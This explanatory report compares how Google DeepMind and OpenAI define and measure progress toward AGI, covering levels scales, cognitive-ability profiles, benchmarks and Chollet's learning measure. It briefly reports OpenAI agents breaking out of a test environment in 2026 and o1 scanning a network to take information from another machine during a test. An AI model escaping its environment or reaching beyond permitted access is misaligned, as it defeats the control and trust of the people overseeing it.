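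The case for endless practice depends on how accurate the worlds are. If Genie lets an agent walk through fences, the agent will learn to do that. If the scoring model mistakes a shed for the barn, training will reward the agent for reaching the wrong place. An agent also cannot learn to manage a task that takes all day in a world that lasts a few minutes. Most of SIMA's published results come from games, so it is unclear how much of its skill would carry over to a robot in a kitchen. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page still featured Genie and SIMA 2 in November 2026, alongside the company's robotics models.

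### The change of leadership in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the laboratory and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the change in memos to staff (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

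Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close and wanted time to influence how it turns out. Reuters reported that the change came when Google had missed its planned June release of its flagship Gemini model and investors feared it was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain and helped lead Gemini, left at the same time with three other prominent researchers to start a company that would pursue discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet did not explain the timing. Pichai told staff that the laboratory had to speed up and was focused on the areas where it needed to improve, so commercial pressure probably played some part, whatever Hassabis's own reasons were.

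Six weeks later, Hassabis, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which does not build models. Legg is its managing editor. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that the institute's directors want to make academic research accessible to the public and expect contributors to disagree. The first essays on its website include an assessment of eleven economic policies for a world with advanced AI and a proposal by Hassabis for testing frontier models. Constantin reports that in the launch essay, the three directors concede that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps to close soon.

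One of the institute's essays, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), proposes that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can, rather than as a single system. This complicates the company's definition, because a group might cover every human ability even though none of its agents does. One agent might remember, another plan and a third understand physical space. Burnell and colleagues test whole systems rather than their parts, so they could count such a group as one system. They would still have to check that the agents can combine their abilities on a task that needs all of those abilities at once.

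### How its approach differs from OpenAI's

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more alike than they were ten years ago. Both began with reinforcement learning and games, and both now build large reasoning models and use them as agents. Both are still scaling, and Pichai said in July 2026 that competing at the next frontier would require "much larger base models" (9to5Google, 2026). Both are also interested in automating AI research. Constantin notes that a DeepMind executive has linked the company's spending on AI to machines that improve themselves. For safety, OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning. Google also monitors Argon's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop it, according to Business Today.

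OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ more in how many kinds of system they develop. OpenAI has closed its robotics team and its video generator, though it continues some video research for use in robots. Google DeepMind still offers separate models for video, music, robotics and explorable worlds. It has an advantage here because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. However, Pichai told investors that Google's first priority in allocating TPUs was to compete at the frontier of AGI development, and that it was applying much of its computing power to Gemini 4. Google has not published how much computing power the other projects receive.

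The two companies also approach science differently. DeepMind began the second step of its founders' plan, applying AI to science, before achieving AGI. In 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years, and the work won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is useless for anything else, so it brought the company no closer to a general system, but it showed that AI could solve an important scientific problem without being general. The laboratory has since built other specialist systems, including AlphaProof for mathematical proofs and AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms. OpenAI gives priority to automating AI research and expects scientific progress to follow from it.

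That difference may be shrinking. Google now promotes Gemini as a scientific tool. Financial Express reports that Argon has contributed to research on quantum error correction, fusion reactors and new enzymes, and that Google plans to give 10,000 scientists six months of free access to its coding platform. Hassabis had done the most to make science the laboratory's purpose, but in August he moved into a job with few direct reports, a Google spokesperson told Reuters. He can still advise on research, but Kavukcuoglu now decides whether a protein model or a better coding agent gets the chips when both need them.

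The companies' definitions of AGI also give them different reasons to fix a weakness. If a system did accounting perfectly but could not find its way back through an unfamiliar building, OpenAI could leave the problem alone as long as few jobs required that skill. Google DeepMind would have to fix it even if no customer would pay for the improvement, and that would take research like Genie and SIMA.

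## How do the two companies' scales of AI levels work?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a scale with five steps toward or beyond AGI, but the steps measure different things. Google DeepMind's researchers rank systems by how well they perform most mental tasks compared with people. OpenAI ranks systems by what they can do, from holding a conversation to doing the work of an organization. The same model can therefore be near the bottom of one scale and near the top of the other.

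### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, introduced the scale, which they call "Levels of AGI". Legg was one of the eight authors. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests, including OpenAI's Charter and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. From these they drew six principles:

- A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person.
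- It should require both breadth and skill. A chatbot that attempts every kind of problem but is often wrong has only breadth.
- It should cover mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- It should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, because laws or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use.
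- Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even if a quiz would be easier to score.
- A definition should mark stages along the way, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation, instead of a single finish line.

Morris and colleagues credit the Charter with offering economic value as a possible measure, but they doubt that it captures aspects of intelligence such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence.

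Google DeepMind's scale is a grid. The rows show how well a system performs, and the columns show whether it is narrow or general. The company chose the examples below in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
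| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 percent of the comparison group. From the Competent level upward, that group contains only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most mental tasks, and it may do better on some.

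Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall. They did not mean that AGI had arrived in the usual sense. They used the levels to sort rival definitions of AGI, and put the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at the Emerging level. Legg's own earlier definition fitted Competent best, and the Charter's fitted Exceptional. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree about whether it is AGI because they have different levels in mind.

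A revision in September 2025 changed the name of the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but left the 2023 placements as they were.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because designers and users choose how much freedom to give a system. The scale starts with no AI. At the next two levels, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and then a consultant, such as a model that summarises documents on request. It then becomes a collaborator, which works with a person as an equal, and an expert, which leads the work while a person gives feedback. The highest level is an agent that acts entirely on its own. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people may not want it. For example, the owner of a self-driving car might still drive for pleasure.

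In 2023 the researchers expected fully autonomous agents to become practical once AI reached about the Exceptional level. Companies began selling agents much sooner. But the researchers' top level also requires an agent to act as people intend without constant supervision, and to know when to consult them. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 did not meet that condition.

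### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's leaders presented their scale at a staff meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported on it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists short definitions of the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, while NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* gives fuller ones, partly from a company spokesperson.

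| Stage | Short definition | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | converses in ordinary language | the same |
| 2: Reasoners | solves problems at a human level | solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | takes actions | spends several days taking actions for a user |
| 4: Innovators | aids in invention | comes up with new innovations |
| 5: Organizations | does the work of an organization | the same |

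At the meeting, the leaders said OpenAI was at the first stage and close to the second. They considered the scale a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments. Two months later, after the release of o1, Altman said the model was taking the company to the beginning of the second stage. He expected the move to agents to follow "relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). OpenAI's targets of an AI research intern for 2026 and an automated researcher for 2028 are hard to place on this scale, because an intern that runs experiments is an agent but also helps with innovation.

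Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the term AGI does not appear in the five stages. AGI could arrive at the fourth stage, the fifth, or a later one that OpenAI had not described. The Charter does not settle this, because a system that outperformed people at most individual jobs would meet its definition of AGI, yet many copies of that system might still fail to run a company together. Axios also doubted that "human-level problem solving" was any easier to specify than AGI.

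### Placing GPT-6 Astra on both scales

GPT-6 Astra gets very different ratings on the two scales.

An assessor using Google DeepMind's grid first chooses a column, narrow or general. Astra belongs to a line of models that write, program, operate computers and carry out research projects, so it goes in the general column. That column also requires the ability to learn new skills. Current systems have this ability only to a limited degree, but so did the chatbots of 2023, which Morris and colleagues counted as general.

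The assessor then compares Astra with skilled adults, task by task. Astra is probably at the Expert level or higher at finding weaknesses in computer systems, since OpenAI rates it a critical cybersecurity risk. But such models still fail some ordinary office tasks, and the overall level depends on how a model performs on most tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about what might follow AGI, treats the Competent level as the threshold for AGI. A version that cites results from October 2026 describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". By that judgement, Astra is still Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023, although Astra is far better at its strongest tasks.

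On OpenAI's scale, Astra easily passes the first two stages, because o1 had already reached the start of the second two years earlier. Astra also passes the third by the short definition, since it takes actions on a computer. The fuller description requires a system to work for several days. OpenAI reports that its systems complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. That is not quite the same test, because a model might finish one of those tasks in an afternoon.

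A model that carries out research projects clearly aids in invention, so Astra meets the short definition of stage four. It is less clear that Astra meets the fuller definition, which requires it to come up with innovations of its own. OpenAI's systems have proved new theorems, but the definition does not specify whether a theorem counts or whether the system has to invent something like a drug or an engine. Stage three is therefore the safer answer by the fuller definitions. Astra does not reach stage five, because OpenAI's research intern still needs people to define its tasks and direct its work.

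These results are compatible because OpenAI's definitions require a system to do a certain kind of thing without specifying in how many fields, while Google DeepMind's levels require it to do well at most things.

### Which tasks, which people and how many?

The placement on Google DeepMind's scale is a judgement because Morris and colleagues did not propose a test. They suggested that a test should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, among other abilities. Nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do, so they wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. The choice of tasks could easily change the result. For example, Astra would do better on a list with a lot of programming than on one with mostly office errands.

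Morris and colleagues also declined to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expected the figure to be very high but below 100 percent, because people's abilities are uneven too. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that passing "the majority" is enough for practical purposes.

A model's level can depend heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most." Suppose testers agree on 200 tasks, and a model matches at least an unskilled person on all of them, the median skilled adult on 170 (85 percent) and the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 120 (60 percent). If "most" means more than half, the model is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 80 percent, the model is only Competent, and if it means at least 90 percent, the model is Emerging, like the chatbots of 2023.

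The kind of task the model does badly also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20 percent. Few employers will care if the 30 tasks below the median are unusual word puzzles, but the model will have trouble in almost any job if all 30 require remembering what a colleague said last week.

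Part of the difficulty is that the grid has only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, criticised the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates a system separately for generality, autonomy, efficacy (its ability to affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. An assessor could then record that a model is highly skilled but only moderately broad. This is more informative than a yes or no, though someone still has to decide where each level of generality begins.

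Google DeepMind's researchers have not used a single comparison group. The 2023 scale, Levels of AGI, compares AI with people who have the relevant skill. Genewein and colleagues describe its Competent level as roughly median human performance, without limiting the comparison to skilled people. This sets a lower bar for specialised tasks such as programming, but they still consider current models insufficiently general. Burnell and colleagues call the 2023 scale a first step and prefer to compare AI with a representative sample of adults. OpenAI's second stage has a similar gap because it does not specify the subject of the doctorate, and a historian with a doctorate is a weak standard for a physics problem.

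### Do the steps come in order?

Google DeepMind's levels are ordered by definition, because a system at the 99th percentile on a task is also above the 90th. But this order does not predict which abilities will arrive first. Morris and colleagues expected progress to be uneven, and thought it could be dangerous for abilities to arrive in some orders. For example, a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics.

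OpenAI's stages are different abilities, so their order is a prediction about which abilities AI will develop first, and the evidence for it is mixed. OpenAI's products have roughly followed this order, from ChatGPT to o1 and then to agents that operate computers. But o1 was already taking actions at the start of the second stage. In one test, Axios reports, it had to break into software that turned out not to be running, so it scanned the network and got the information it needed from another machine. AlphaFold 2 is a clearer exception because it was helping scientists two years before ChatGPT came out, yet it cannot hold a conversation. OpenAI could reply that the stages apply only to general systems.

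That reply does not work for current models, which are general and can prove new theorems but still fail some ordinary office tasks. They have some of the abilities of an Innovator without being fully reliable Agents. OpenAI could keep its stages in order by requiring a system to be reliable across many fields before it counts as reaching a stage. Current models would then count as being at an earlier stage, but neither version of the definitions includes this requirement.

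Google DeepMind researchers have since tried to measure this unevenness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues describe an AGI level as a "floor" of general capability with peaks rising above it. (This is Dan Altman, not OpenAI's chief executive.) For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how widely those scores vary.

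As an illustration, the researchers compared two Gemini models on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the exam, where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its score was 1.99 standard deviations above that average, or in about the top 3 percent. On the puzzles it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2, which put it in about the bottom 16 percent. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both, scoring 14.25 on the exam and 75 percent on the puzzles. The gap between its two results was also smaller, and the researchers' index of unevenness fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The comparison shows that a weakness in one generation may disappear in the next, though two tasks are too few to show that models are becoming more even in general.

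The researchers expect AI systems' abilities to remain uneven, though they say this may be temporary. They also suggest that a system could replace workers in some sectors even if its weakest abilities are only at the Competent level, as long as its strongest abilities match the work. An accountant could therefore lose work to a system two levels below the one that Morris and colleagues had matched to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

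## Can AI be compared with people one mental ability at a time?

Researchers have two detailed plans for comparing AI with people ability by ability, but nobody appears to have fully carried out either one on a current model. Google DeepMind published its plan in March 2026, and it partly supplies the test that the company's five levels lacked. A large group of academics and AI researchers published the other plan in October 2025 and used it to score GPT-4 and GPT-5.

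Both plans keep abilities separate because AI systems are "jagged", meaning they outperform nearly everyone on some tasks and fail others that people find easy. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) gives the example of models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. Hassabis said in February 2026 that this unevenness had to be eliminated before AGI could arrive, and that he expected AGI in five to eight years.

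Unevenness also makes test results harder to interpret. An employer can safely assume that an applicant with a mathematics degree can count the cups on a table, but evaluators have to test whether an AI system that does well in mathematics can do the same.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew up their list of mental faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and the last two in the table are composites, which require several of the others at once.

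| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in information from the senses or from text | counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | producing text, speech or actions | moving a mouse pointer |
| Attention | focusing on what matters | ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | gaining new knowledge and skills | picking up a task by watching someone do it |
| Memory | keeping track of information over time | remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
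| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | working out what follows from two facts |
| Metacognition | knowing and controlling one's own thinking | recognising that an answer may be wrong |
| Executive functions | pursuing a goal | dropping a plan that has stopped working |
| Problem solving | finding solutions within a particular field | repairing a faulty program |
| Social cognition | interpreting social situations and responding well | noticing that a customer is upset |

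The ten faculties do not include creativity. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively, because judging the quality of truly new work is highly subjective. They do include some of its ingredients, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking, which comes under executive functions. Hassabis, however, considers creativity essential to AGI, so a system could do very well in all ten faculties and still fall short of his standard.

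### How the comparison would work

Under the plan, testers give an AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and work out what share of the people the system beats. The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge people gain at school and in adult life.

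Suppose a system does better than 430 of the 1,000 people in a sample on the attention tasks, and better than 990 of them on the memory tasks. It is then at the 43rd percentile for attention and the 99th for memory. Ten such percentiles, one for each ability, make up its cognitive profile.

The researchers think a system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The faculties are correlated in people, so the true share would be larger, but still a minority.

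Their most demanding example is a system that scores at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, which could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. Even then, the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. A somewhat stronger test would require the system to match or beat the best score in the sample on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

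The paper's charts profile three hypothetical systems to illustrate what results could look like. One has clear weaknesses, one is above the human median in every ability, and one is better than everyone in the sample. The charts contain no measurements of Gemini or any other real model.

Producing a real profile would also require decisions that the paper leaves open. Testers could combine a system's results on all the tasks for a faculty, or use a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. Burnell and colleagues ask for a margin of uncertainty around each score, since a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test and a system may answer differently on another try. Without that margin, readers could not tell whether a difference between the 48th and 53rd percentiles was meaningful.

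### What the contest produced

When the plan came out, the abilities with the fewest good tests were learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore ran a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, with one track for each ability. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track, and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. The contest was open from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and the organisers promised results on June 1.

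*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, explains how a two-person team won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games in which the best strategy changes partway through. In the Farm Games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal then shifts, and a half-built farm may become useless. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, but then kept building it.

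The Battle Games give each side three creatures, and the player has to discover which types beat which. An open model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match on its third turn but then rechecked worse ones for several turns. It finally committed around turn 13, just as the game reversed the rules, and it did not adapt.

These are recognisable failures of planning and flexibility. All five human testers found the Battle Games quite trivial, but five people are far too few for a percentile, since each accounts for 20 points. zxsimon also doubts how much the games reveal about real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking mental tests to success in jobs, but there is little such evidence for language models. A model's score can also depend on how the tester words the instructions.

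An entry like Turn Bench provides tasks for one faculty. To build a profile, Google DeepMind would need tasks for the other nine and a large sample of people to attempt them all. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published a profile of any real system.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did score real models. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI.

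The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most major intelligence tests. The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at folding them, the two skills probably belong to one broader ability. The theory puts dozens of narrow skills like these at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top.

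Hendrycks and colleagues give each broad ability 10 points out of 100. A system has to score 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
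| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
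| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The questions are often simple. One asks whether a shopper will know that a sealed can of crisps has gone mouldy inside. Another tests long-term storage by asking about the plot of a film that the user showed the system last weekend. Neither model could retain anything of that kind. Both also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, a skill tested with questions such as one about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

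GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Extending the trend to predict a score of 87 two years later would therefore be a mistake. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models.

The totals are also less exact than they look, because two graders may score the same system differently. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of providing a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system by hand. They also did not test a sample of people to measure how the well-educated adult in their definition performs. A score of 100 represents mastery of everything on the list, which they say is more than a college degree implies. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier efforts that they think do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons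 with people. For example, metacognition is one of Google DeepMind's faculties but is not a separate ability among the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues list.

### What happens when ten scores become one

A system that scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 81. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. A system that scores 60 on all ten abilities gets 60 by either method, so it ranks below the first system on the arithmetic mean but above it on the geometric mean.

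The arithmetic mean treats generality as a total amount of ability, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for a user who can choose which tasks to give the system and do the rest themselves. The geometric mean treats the abilities as dependent on one another, so a system that completely lacks one scores zero for generality. This fits a job that needs every ability every day.

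Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the ability scores, although they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the overall score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should penalise such gaps. Fourati raises each score to a power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then undoes the power. With p at 1 this gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. As p falls further, weak scores pull the average down more, until only the worst score counts. Fourati averages the results for every p from 1 down to −1. On this measure, GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets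 24 percent.

The weakness of this approach is its sensitivity to scores near zero. If the system in the example had scored 1 instead of 0 on its tenth ability, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 57, while its arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 81. One lenient grader could cause that change. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to avoid multiplying by zero, and reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, so the reported figure depends on the size of the replacement. A replacement ten times smaller would have brought it below 13 percent.

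Still, the method shows which improvements would matter most if the abilities do depend on one another. If GPT-5's long-term storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent and nothing else in the table changed, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Google DeepMind's definition of AGI requires all human cognitive abilities, so one serious weakness is enough to disqualify a system. This makes the definition stricter than either mean, and a system's lowest score matters more than any average in deciding whether it qualifies.

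### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google researchers published on November 24, 2026, provides more recent evidence of unevenness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people should be able to answer. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign.

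The researchers collected AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and used them to decide which basic skills to test. They then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 failed at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Finally, they grouped the questions into families of four close variants.

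The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86 percent, ranging from about 81 to 92. Given several chances, all five could answer at least one question in every family, so they had the necessary skills but did not apply them every time.

Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But the lower figure is the one that matters to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, because even a low error rate produces regular mistakes over many tasks. The gap was far wider for weaker models, reaching 80 percentage points for one.

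Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from that misreading.

The exam cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, since the researchers chose questions that some model had got wrong. It also does not place models at a percentile of human performance, so it does not fill in Google DeepMind's profile, though several researchers worked on both projects. It can reveal unevenness that a profile could miss, because a model may have a high average for perception and still fail unpredictably at the same simple task. Google is looking for more tests of this kind through another Kaggle contest, which Kelly (2026) announced together with the exam in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam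 and a Kaggle hackathon*.

### Do human abilities separate in machines?

Both plans take their categories from the study of people, which may not fit machines. Factor analysis groups skills that tend to vary together from one person to another. People have broadly similar brains, so someone who can remember a list of numbers after reading it can usually do so after hearing it. An AI model gets its skills from training data, which may include trillions of words but much less sound and video, so its skills may not group in the same way.

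GPT-5's detailed scores suggest that the categories used for human mental abilities do not fit AI well. In working memory, it earned full marks for text, half for tasks that combine different kinds of input, a quarter for images and none for sound. Its total of 4 points out of 10 therefore reflects very uneven results rather than a mediocre working memory throughout. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech but none for tasks such as judging whether two made-up words rhyme. In speed, it passed the tests of reading, writing and arithmetic and failed the other seven. Much of GPT-5's unevenness is a gap between text and everything else, and this gap appears within the human categories. The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam fit the same pattern.

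Burnell and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems are likely to develop abilities that aren't on the present list. A person has to see or touch text to read it, for example, while a language model receives it directly as tokens. They therefore list text as a separate kind of perception and ask only that a system understand a passage at least as well as a person reading it would. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into short-term and long-term, but Burnell and colleagues do not, because that division describes mechanisms in the human brain. They care about how well a system keeps track of information, by whatever means. They present the ten faculties as a hypothesis and a starting point for revision.

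Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human categories more firmly. They argue that people are the only available example of general intelligence, and that testing narrow abilities one at a time exposes weaknesses that a system's strengths can hide on broad tasks. They acknowledge that most real tasks draw on several abilities at once, and some of their own tests do too.

How much the objection matters depends on what the scores are for. Testers who want to know whether a system can do everything people can do need a list of human abilities, however the system works inside. The objection is more serious when someone uses a low score to diagnose a fault. An engineer who saw GPT-5's score for working memory and tried to improve working memory in general would waste effort on text, where the model already had full marks. High scores are also less informative than they would be for a person, because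 a machine's success on a few tasks is weaker evidence that it can do others in the same category. Testers therefore need many more tasks per ability for a machine than for a person, which is one reason to test each faculty in several formats, as Burnell and colleagues advise.

zxsimon, who built one of those tests, is still uneasy with the vocabulary. Models behave in ways that people would attribute to mental abilities in a human being, but the comparison breaks down once anyone looks at how the two work inside. On that view, Claude Haiku's unfinished farm shows what the model did, and "poor executive function" is only a convenient label for it.

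### When a tool stands in for an ability

Tools make it even harder to test one ability at a time, because a system can use web search in place of memory. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test a system with its tools. They point out that the brain also has parts with different functions, and that we call people intelligent without testing each part separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about such substitutions, which they call "capability contortions" and think create a false impression of generality. In their view, web search hides the fact that a model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting store of its own experiences. Long inputs can also hide the lack of lasting memory. A developer can paste an entire project into a model's input every morning, and the model will seem to remember it, but this is expensive and fails when a task depends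 on weeks of accumulated detail.

Testers can solve part of the problem by choosing the right questions. Web search can supply the date of the Congress of Vienna but not what a customer said about her allergies last Tuesday, so a test built on private conversations would measure memory even in a system with a browser. Testers could also run each test with and without tools and publish both results, to show both what the model can do alone and what a buyer gets.

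A file of notes is a harder case, because it does hold private experience. Burnell and colleagues could accept such notes as memory, as with the insurer's file of past claims. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might need a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. But they object to workarounds largely because these are expensive and fail on long tasks, so a test that ran for several months could settle much of the disagreement.

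## Can AI learn tasks it has never seen?

The best current models can learn a simple video game they have never seen, without instructions, and usually in fewer moves than people need. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent on a test made up of such games. The test is the third in a series by François Chollet, who wanted to measure how efficiently a machine learns. Learning is one of the five abilities for which Google DeepMind's researchers found the fewest good tests.

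### Why Chollet measures learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, who then worked at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. They can make a system as good at chess as they like this way without making it better at anything else. AlphaZero, for example, played tens of millions of games against itself. A person who reached the same strength after a few thousand games would have learned far more from each one.

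Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. In simplified form, his measure for one task is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution goes beyond what the system encountered in training. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a difficulty of 60, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 20 units of experience and the other needs 590, the first scores 60 ÷ (10 + 20), or 2, and the second scores 60 ÷ (10 + 590), or 0.1. Nobody can calculate the full formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's exactly.

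A practical test can still follow the idea if its tasks are new to everyone and need little prior knowledge. Chollet allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, which young children already have. They understand that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and that a shape can be inside another shape. His puzzles contain no language and require no factual knowledge.

### A puzzle in words

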